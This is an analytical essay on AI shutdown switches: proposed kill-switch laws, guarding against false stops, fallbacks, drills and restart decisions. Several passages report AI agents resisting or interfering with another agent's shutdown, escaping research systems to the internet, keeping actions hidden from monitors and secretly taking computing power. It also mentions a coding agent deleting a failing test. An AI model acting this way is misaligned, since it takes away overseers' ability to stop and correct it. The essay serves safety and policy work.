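Suppose the provider in the running example gets a message, apparently from a government department, ordering it to withdraw its model. The message may be a forgery, a genuine order from a bribed or threatened official, or a lawful order from an honest official who has read a faked or mistaken report. In each case 1,000 hospitals lose the model for no good reason, but no single safeguard would prevent all three. Checking for a valid digital signature exposes the forgery, and threshold authorisation makes it harder to obtain an order through bribes or threats. To guard against a faked or mistaken report, someone independent has to examine the evidence quickly.

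The rules about who may order a shutdown are part of the shutdown switch's security. Several governments are now writing such rules, and most drafts focus more on making a shutdown possible than on preventing a wrongful one.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

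The revenue test could leave out the newest models, which officials know least about. If the $500 million has to come from a single model, a model launched in June 2026 is outside the law for the rest of that year because it earned nothing in 2025. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been excluded for this reason. If revenue from the company's earlier models also counts, the law might have covered them. The wording seems to allow either reading. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle the question in its rules, which are due within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

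A developer that publishes an open-weight model without hosting it also appears not to be covered by the law. CISA might try to change this when it updates the definitions, because it must then consider how companies release their models. Lieu has concentrated on closed models, and argued in August that the bill was urgent because these models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

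A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The sponsors' press release also lists throttling, or slowing the model down, but the text doesn't require it. The secretary of Homeland Security must, however, consider requiring a graduated set of measures, which could include throttling, disabling one of the model's abilities, or moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

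The company would keep the shutdown controls. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. This is a security advantage because there would be no government login to steal.

### When Homeland Security could order a stop

The secretary could act after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down. The second is behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is the model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its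 safety restrictions without permission.

These triggers differ greatly in severity. Ten deaths is late to intervene, but pursuing an unintended goal could be as minor as a coding agent deleting a failing test so that its program appears to work. A cautious secretary might wait for the deaths, while one who disliked a company could probably find an unintended goal in its records within a week.

The incident also has to have happened already. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could then act earlier, but would be relying on a prediction, which is easier to get wrong than a finding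 about a past incident and harder for the company to disprove.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the Kill Switch Act as an answer to two events of the summer, the break-in at Hugging Face and the suspension of Anthropic's models. The bill seems unlikely to cover either. The government suspended the models because of a way around their safeguards, and a weakness that nobody has yet exploited doesn't obviously fit any of the bill's triggers.

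The break-in probably falls under the exemption for "red-teaming or other structured testing", as CyberScoop complained. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so a lawyer might argue that the exemption doesn't apply, but that definition covers "other structured testing" less clearly. The bill may fit the break-in poorly because the printed draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. That date also weakens the complaint, reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

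### An order that stays in force during the appeal

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials must use an audit, an inspection or similar means to check that it has done so. The company can use the saved parameters to restore the model if the shutdown was a mistake.

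The proportionality test compares the order with the danger but does not mention the harm the shutdown itself would cause, which also determines whether a shutdown is worthwhile. The secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but that may be years before an emergency, at a time when far fewer hospitals depend on the model. The U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't say that an order is unlawful if the secretary ignores the hospitals, though a sensible secretary would consider them anyway.

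A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The text does not prevent the court from suspending an order while it considers the case, but it sets no deadline for the court.

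If an appeal automatically suspended an order, a company could defeat any emergency stop by filing one and keeping the model running for five days. But the delay is expensive when the order is wrong. If the 1,000 hospitals lose $100 million a day, they lose $500 million before the secretary has to answer, even if the company appeals within minutes. The hospitals have no right to petition under the bill. The order also doesn't expire, so it could remain in force after the emergency unless the secretary or a court ended it.

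A company that earns $500 million a year from its AI makes about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order would ruin it fairly quickly. A company that earns $36.5 billion a year makes $100 million a day, so it could lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying. The government would then need the attorney general to seek a court order, which the bill also allows.

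### No duty to guard the switch

The bill as introduced does not require a company to protect its shutdown capability from unauthorised use. A company must "maintain" the capability, but the bill does not specify who may use it, how many people must approve, or how the company should check that an order from Homeland Security is genuine. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, so the committee had not sent the House an amended version that might add these requirements.

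CISA could fill part of this gap without Congress. It must publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems within 180 days of enactment, and these could include signed orders and threshold authorisation. But a company that ignored voluntary standards would not break the law. The bill does treat sabotage of a shutdown order as a covered incident, in wording broad enough to include sabotage by a human hacker. The government could therefore respond after an attacker blocks a shutdown, though the obvious response is another order through the same shutdown path. The bill has no equivalent provision for an attacker who causes a false shutdown.

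The US government already has a procedure for checking orders to shut down mobile phone networks. It wrote Standard Operating Procedure 303 after officials cut mobile service in several New York tunnels following the London bombings of July 2005. A state's homeland security adviser or a Homeland Security official sends the request to one federal centre, which asks questions to establish that the shutdown is necessary and confirms the decision to the phone companies. A similar process restores the service. Much of the procedure is secret, so outsiders can't judge how good the questions are, but the phone companies know which office should contact them.

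An AI law could copy this in a few lines by requiring a signature made with a key that Homeland Security keeps for the purpose, and a call back to a number the company already has. The two checks might take five minutes, and the law could also protect staff from the $20 million fine for that delay.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress had a similar argument in 2010. That June, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" and impose emergency measures on the operators of critical infrastructure. Critics called it an internet kill switch, and civil liberties groups feared that a president could use such a vague power to cut off lawful speech. Lieberman added to these fears when he said on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the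 United States needed the same ability.

The sponsors answered that the president already had a broader power under the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. They presented their bill as a more precise replacement for use against cyberattacks. Lieu's office makes much the same argument about AI when it complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

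This is a good argument if the new power replaces the old one, or at least limits it. The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention export controls, so if it passed, a government that could not prove a covered incident could presumably still try an export order, without the new law's limits.

The 2010 bill was also more careful than the AI bill. It required emergency measures to be the least disruptive feasible, and the measures lapsed after 30 days unless officials renewed them. These protections did not satisfy the critics. After Egypt cut off its internet in January 2011, the senators introduced a new version that explicitly denied the president and other officials any authority to shut down the internet. It also let companies challenge in court a decision to classify their systems as critical infrastructure. That bill did not become law either.

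The critics argued that a later president could use any power the bill's wording allowed. They never showed that the sponsors intended to silence anyone, but the sponsors eventually accepted the argument and changed the wording. AI bills are harder to fix this way because their purpose is to let officials shut down models, so sponsors can't promise that officials will never do it. Sponsors can limit how long an order lasts and specify what officials must prove.

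### Other ways to assign the power

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave the decision with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and make the developer responsible for using it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to speed up the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended duty would cover ordinary software, including programs that help doctors with prescriptions. Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay.

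Paul's worry is partly about drafting, and the thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most medical software. But if a prescription program uses one of the largest models, stopping the model also stops the program, even if the program has no shutdown switch of its own.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 on independently verified shutoffs. Independent verification would address a weakness in Lieu's bill, which requires an audit only after an emergency order. An inspector who tests the switch in advance can find a fault while there is still time to repair it. But a governor's order directs state agencies, and a new duty on private companies would normally require a law. In November, an expert panel recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown, but its recommendation was only advisory.

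In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled and to state in writing when they would do so. A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Lieu's bill does not require the person deciding on a shutdown to consider this stop cost at the time. SB 1047 would also have required protection against unauthorised access to the model. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it focused on a model's size and cost rather than on how people used it.

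The European Union's AI Act divides the power to stop an AI system. The people who oversee a high-risk system, such as hospital staff, must be able to stop it. National authorities can order a company to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it or recall it, within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall can disable it for those who already have it. With a deadline of up to about three weeks, these orders resemble ordinary product recalls more than emergency stops. The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models.

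The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring secure shutdown controls. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter the systems' use or performance, which would plausibly include an attack on the stop button. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also protect the models and the infrastructure they run on.

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add an emergency shutdown power for AI. The bill deals with the security of essential services and, as introduced, already covered large data centres and let ministers give directions on national security grounds. Ministers could enforce a shutdown order against servers in Britain, but they would have much more trouble stopping a model that runs on servers in Virginia and that British hospitals use over the internet.

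| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee at the last report, on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Introduced; Trahan outlined changes in November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September |
| California's executive order | No new shutdown power for officials yet | Issued in September; the panel's proposal is not law |
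| EU AI Act | The system's overseers; national authorities and the Commission | Law, but the stop duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
| UK amendment | Ministers | Proposal |
| SB 1047 | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |

The American bills all face obstacles to becoming law. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to start again. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Senator Mark Warner on why Congress is slow: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Congress writes a law in the week after a disaster, it is unlikely to include much about false stops.

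### Company, government or shared control

The company can order a shutdown faster than the government can, because it has the records and the engineers and doesn't need to persuade anyone outside. Lieu's bill gives a company 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it, so Homeland Security might hear about an emergency two weeks late. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. That seems right unless the company calls for help or the damage is already public.

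But a company that can act quickly may not want to, since it would lose revenue but perhaps suffer little of the harm. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports Lieu's bill, points out that no law guarantees that a company can shut its system down. Kennedy's bill would ensure that companies have this ability, but it would not address their possible reluctance to use it.

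The best reason for government shutdown orders is that they can overcome a company's reluctance. The risk is that officials will use them to punish a company, or issue them on evidence that nobody else may see. Supporters cite a poll in which 86% of American voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu attributes the poll to the AI Policy Institute. As the office describes it, the question was whether the capability should exist, so a voter could favour it and still prefer Kennedy's answer about who should use it.

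Foreign customers have reason to distrust both arrangements. A hospital in Lyon that uses an American model has no vote in American elections and little influence over an American company. Leaving the decision to the company would not protect the hospital from the US government, as the June suspension showed. The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* reports that the Trump administration has been playing down talk abroad that it holds an AI kill switch. A law that gave Homeland Security an explicit shutdown power would make such talk harder to play down, although foreign governments would at least know the conditions for its use.

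An international body could give those customers a say in shutdowns. If three of five governments had to approve a stop, one government could not cut off the others to win a trade dispute. But three governments could also block a stop that the other two badly needed, and getting approval from several capitals takes time. The country where the servers are could still order the company to ignore the vote. Such a body has little political support in Washington. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A day later, the heads of two leading AI companies urged the Security Council to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

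Courts are a more practical way to share control. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block the release of a model it considers unsafe. Asking a judge first makes sense for an unreleased model, because nobody depends on it yet and a week's delay does little harm. For a model already in use, the company could pause it at any time, and the government could order a stop without asking a judge first, but the order would expire after 24 hours unless a court extended it. A false order would then cost the 1,000 hospitals at most $100 million, provided that officials could not issue another one the next day.

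This arrangement lets two parties stop the model, so it would produce more false stops than company control alone, though most would be short. It would also need a judge on call at weekends with access to someone who understands the evidence. The hospital in Lyon would benefit from the time limit, but it would still need the right to be heard before the court extended the order. An American law could grant that right, but none of these bills does.

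## Fallbacks, drills and restarting after a stop

Hospitals still have patients to treat after a shutdown, whoever orders it. A fallback, something to use in place of the AI, helps them do that and also makes the shutdown switch easier to protect. In the earlier example, working fallbacks at nine in ten hospitals cut the cost of a one-day stop from $100 million to $10 million.

If a one-day stop would prevent $10 billion of possible harm, the provider needs a 1% chance of that harm to justify the stop without fallbacks, but only a 0.1% chance with them. The provider can therefore act on weaker evidence, which usually means acting sooner. Fallbacks also reduce the damage an attacker can do with a one-day false stop by a factor of ten, to $10 million, which is less than the $20 million it might cost to capture the switch. Unlike an extra keyholder, a fallback helps against both false stops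 and failed ones.

### Stopping less than everything

A provider can also make a stop less disruptive by stopping only part of the service. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction that a company can place on a hosted model after release and combine as needed.

| Restriction | Examples | What a hospital would need |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | A place on the approved list before the emergency |
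| On frequency | Cap requests per hour | A rule for which patients' records go first |
| On abilities | Filter answers, or shorten the text the model can read at once | Tests of its software with the weaker model |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off tools such as web browsing | Staff to do the banned tasks |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | A complete replacement |

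A restriction that most users barely notice can be severe for others. If the provider reduces how much text the model can read at once, requests above the new limit fail. In a hospital that uses the model to summarize patient records, the summaries would fail first for the sickest patients, who tend to have the longest records and need the summaries most.

An approved list lets safety-critical customers keep the model while everyone else loses it, but it makes their accounts worth stealing. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, outsiders use a leaked model to get around the safeguards on a more capable one. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but shuts the model down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In another case, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. An automatic rule cuts off all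 but essential customers. About 15% of the answers those customers get are still unrelated to their questions, so a hospital might prefer to be cut off too.

O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to permit all these restrictions and to require fallbacks in safety-critical uses. They also suggest exempting emergencies from uptime guarantees, so that a provider does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. They concede that a contract may settle who is liable without preventing the harm, because a customer can sign it and then build an inadequate fallback.

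Companies have withdrawn models readily when little depended on them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models once other firms have built products on them.

### What can take over

The easiest fallback is usually an earlier model from the same provider, because it accepts similar requests. It works well if a recent update caused the problem. But it may have the same flaw, and it probably relies on the same login system and company. In the case of the model that took computing power, the developer refuses to bring back earlier versions until it knows whether they would take it too.

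Another supplier's model avoids some of these weaknesses, but the hospital has to test its instructions on both models and retest them whenever either changes. Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) calls automatic switching between suppliers worth considering but "potentially problematic".

Two suppliers can also fail on the same day. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding on 3 September 2026. ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down*, an article promoting a telecoms company, gives a different cause for each failure. If that is right, a customer could have checked that its main and backup models shared no infrastructure and still lost access to both.

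A fallback can be simpler software that does less than the AI but shares fewer parts with it. Thoughtworks suggests using ordinary keyword search when an AI search or summary fails. A hospital could show doctors the patient's allergies, current drugs and latest test results without summarising them. This would need a working records system but no language model.

Manual work needs the least technology, but staff still need telephones, email and access to the records. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, Microsoft's email service and the National Security Agency's internal network for classified information. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that bank and NSA sources blamed updates meant to protect systems against AI-assisted attacks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some patches for flaws found by AI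 caused failures.

Those were ordinary systems of the kind people fall back on when an AI stops. A wave of AI-assisted hacking could lead a government to shut down a model and companies to rush out updates in the same week, and those updates might break the fallbacks just when customers need them.

### A bank's first minute, hour and day

The bank in the running example uses the model to check 48,000 unusual payments a day, or about 2,000 an hour. The example and its figures are invented.

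At the start of the first minute, when the model stops answering, about 33 payments are waiting. Unless the provider sends a specific message, the bank's software can't tell a shutdown from a slow connection. If the software keeps retrying, the payments pile up. If it approves them instead, the bank has stopped screening payments without anyone deciding that it should. A prepared bank has programmed its software to hold every payment for ten seconds and then apply simpler rules. It also freezes any instructions its AI agents have already queued.

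During the first hour, the rules release payments under $200 to people the customer has paid before. That covers 1,500 of the 2,000 payments, and the bank holds the other 500. Meanwhile, its staff try to find out why the provider stopped the model. If the latest update made the model approve fraudulent payments, the previous version may be a safe fallback, but the bank has to recheck everything the new version approved. If someone has broken into the provider's systems, the bank shouldn't trust either version. If the provider doesn't know the cause, the bank should assume there was a break-in.

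The bank holds 12,000 payments a day, and its 60 staff can each check 100, so the backlog is 6,000 after the first day and 12,000 after the second. A second supplier's model could check the rest if the bank had tested it beforehand. Otherwise the bank has to reduce demand, perhaps by suspending large instant transfers, and check wages and medical bills before online shopping.

An analyst in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* uses the term "minimum viable company" for the services and equipment a business must restore to keep operating. With AI, he says, these can include prompts, configuration data and the accounts that agents use. A bank that stored its only copy of its screening instructions in the provider's system would lose them along with the model, and would have no instructions to give the second supplier's model.

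The bank's simple rules are also easier to cheat than the model. A fraudster with 10,000 stolen accounts could send a few dollars from each to a recipient he controls, wait a month, and then cause a false stop. Taking $190 from each account under the relaxed rules would give him $1.9 million. A fallback that lets payments continue can therefore give an attacker a new reason to cause a shutdown. The bank could limit how much any recipient collects during a stop, but this would delay some honest payments.

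### What drills can show

Few organisations know whether their plans would work. According to ITPro, the security company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure, but the finding is plausible because most companies adopted agents recently.

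*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill and punishing companies that don't comply. It compares these drills to the hourly tests of the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

If losses grew steadily over the day, a five-minute stop would cost the 1,000 hospitals about $350,000. That is little to pay for finding out that a provider can't stop its model, or that two hospitals have named each other as their backup. But such a short drill would reveal much less about long stops. After five minutes, the bank would be holding only about 40 payments, which its staff could clear easily. Customers would also know the date and could postpone important work, so the drill might make them look better prepared than they are.

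Drills for agents need to test what happens after the stop. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes giving a test agent several harmless simulated tasks, including a queued message and a queued account update. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Staff then check, without relying on the agent's dashboard, whether the queued actions and any tasks it delegated have stopped and whether its credentials still work.

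Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations run such a drill before giving agents access to any system, and that they test agents as a team. Some evidence supports team testing. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes an experiment on 17 models in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The researchers created those conditions deliberately, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in a real company, but they suggest that an agent that stops reliably when alone may need another test alongside other agents.

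### What other industries learned from drills

For years, Netflix has deliberately switched off its servers during working hours to test whether its service keeps running. It later rehearsed losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. When Amazon's Virginia region had a fault in September 2015, Netflix moved its traffic elsewhere and had only a brief disruption. The rehearsals worked partly because Netflix could undo them quickly and engineers were at their desks.

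Electricity companies face a harder version of the problem, because they can't black out a country for practice. North American grid operators simulate attacks in a large exercise called GridEx every two years, and separately test the generators that would restart the grid after a total blackout. Tests of individual generators can miss a shared weakness. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, most of the generators reserved for restarting the state's grid had trouble at some point. A generator that starts on a mild day may not start when cold has also interrupted its gas supply. An AI provider that tests each fallback separately, while everything else is working, could also miss a weakness that its fallbacks share.

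Financial firms test their backup sites together once a year, on a weekend so that mistakes don't affect real trades. Backup systems can still cause trouble on an ordinary day. In January 2023, an error in handling the disaster-recovery system at the New York Stock Exchange caused the exchange to skip opening auctions, and the prices of many stocks swung wildly.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 during a test for which staff had disabled some of its safety systems. They wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. An AI shutdown drill is far less dangerous, but the people running it may also be tempted to turn off monitoring or grant special access, and then forget to undo these changes.

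A worldwide AI drill would carry risks. Attackers would know when network defenders were without their AI tools. They could also pass off a real attack as a drill, or persuade staff that a genuine stop order was only practice. If governments built one central control to run the drill, that control would become a target even if each provider's own switch was well guarded. It seems wiser to start with one customer or region at a quiet hour, then test a whole provider, and stop several providers together, each using its own switch, only after those drills have gone well.

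### Restarting is a security decision

The provider often has to decide when to restart before it knows whether the stop was genuine. Every hour of delay adds to the damage if the stop was false, but restarting too soon undoes a genuine stop.

Suppose that one day after a shutdown, the provider estimates a 2% chance that its model would still cause $10 billion of harm if restarted, an expected loss of $200 million. Another day of testing would catch the problem half the time, so it is worth $100 million. If the hospitals lose $100 million a day, waiting has no net benefit on average. If good fallbacks reduce their loss to $10 million a day, the extra day is worth ten times its cost. An attacker who wants a dangerous model back online might therefore attack the fallbacks, so that customers demand a restart before the checks are finished.

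Before restarting, the provider should first check that the stop reached every copy, agent and queued task, because a restart can give a surviving agent new resources. It then has to find and fix the cause of the stop, and test that the repair has not created another fault. It should replace any passwords and signing keys that an intruder or agent might hold. It can also compare the stored model's digital fingerprint with a record kept offline, in case someone altered the model during the stop. Finally, customers have to review the requests that have piled up, because people may have already done some of the tasks by hand, such as paying an invoice.

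OpenAI restarted in stages after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that it examined its research jobs one at a time and, in August, gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experimental runs.

After the September incident, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems before it resumed training. Some escaped to the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it addressed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting on 1 October. This is good evidence for testing before a restart, since the flaws would otherwise have remained when training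 resumed.

But OpenAI, which wanted to resume training, also decided that its own repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a separate review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this.

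As an outside check on Anthropic's restart in the summer, the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Mythos 5 went first to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, GovCon Wire reports. Restoring defenders' tools first reduces the harm from the stop, but it also puts a recently suspended model back where a mistake could do the most damage. A provider less sure of its repair might start with customers who could easily cope with another failure.

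### Who may turn the model back on

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside auditors involved. They say the company should consider retiring the model if no adequate repair exists. They leave open the exact requirements for a restart and the role outsiders should have.

They describe two precedents for making a stop easier than a restart. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the production line could pull a cord to pause it. In the trials of COVID-19 vaccines, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial, which was slow but prevented the company from resuming on its own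 judgment that the vaccine was safe.

For the hospitals' model, one keyholder might be able to order a short pause, but a restart after a serious alarm would need three of the five keyholders, including one who doesn't report to the model's product team. A person who can stop the model but not restart it is also less useful to an attacker who wants it kept running.

The extra approvals help an attacker who wants a false stop to last, because he only has to keep three of the five approvers from responding. The provider therefore needs deputies for the approvers and a deadline for reviewing the evidence, though a missed deadline should not restart the model automatically.

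A provider should not restart a model immediately after finding that a stop order was forged. Whoever forged it has obtained a key or found another way into the shutdown path, and may have changed other things too. The provider can investigate the model's behaviour less than it would after a genuine stop, since nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but it has to investigate the intruder more. It should also contact the supposed sender directly, because somebody who wanted to undo a genuine stop could claim that the order was forged.

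### Backing up the service without backing up the model

Redundancy keeps a service running through an attack, but spare machines that run the same model can also keep that model running after an emergency shutdown. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* gives the example of financial systems, which may move to another region or start a backup copy when a data centre goes offline. They would do this whether the cause was a fire or a government order.

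The hospitals need patient summaries, but they don't need this model to write them. A provider can let copies of the model replace one another after an accident but not after a valid stop order.

| Event | Other copies of the model | The hospitals' service |
|---|---|---|
| A power failure at one site | Take over automatically | Continues as normal |
| A valid stop order | Stay off everywhere | Moves to another model, simpler software or people |
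| An unexplained loss of contact | Wait for confirmation | Uses the fallback in the meantime |

The software that starts spare copies has to check whether a stop order is in force. Otherwise an operator could shut down the model in one region and the software could restart it in another. An attacker who can fool this check can keep the model running by making a stop order look like a power failure, or take down every copy by making a power failure look like a stop order. When staff can't tell which has happened, waiting to start the spare copies does little harm if the hospitals have a good fallback. Without one, the provider will be tempted to start them at once.

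The provider also needs a stored copy of the model in case an attacker deletes the others. It can keep that copy offline, where no failover program can start it, and require the same approvals for running it as for any other restart.

Another company's model is a separate backup only if the same danger does not affect it. In the paper's case of the leaked model, officials and companies discuss whether to withdraw other models too. An essential service should therefore have at least one fallback that needs no advanced AI, even if it is slow.

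Some hospitals may want to keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own computers. The copy would keep running through an outage or shutdown order at an outside company, but that company also couldn't stop it if something went wrong. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a small model that only summarises records and has no internet access, because the hospital's own staff can switch it off. It is much less reasonable for a capable agent with access to other systems.

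For some tasks, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start.
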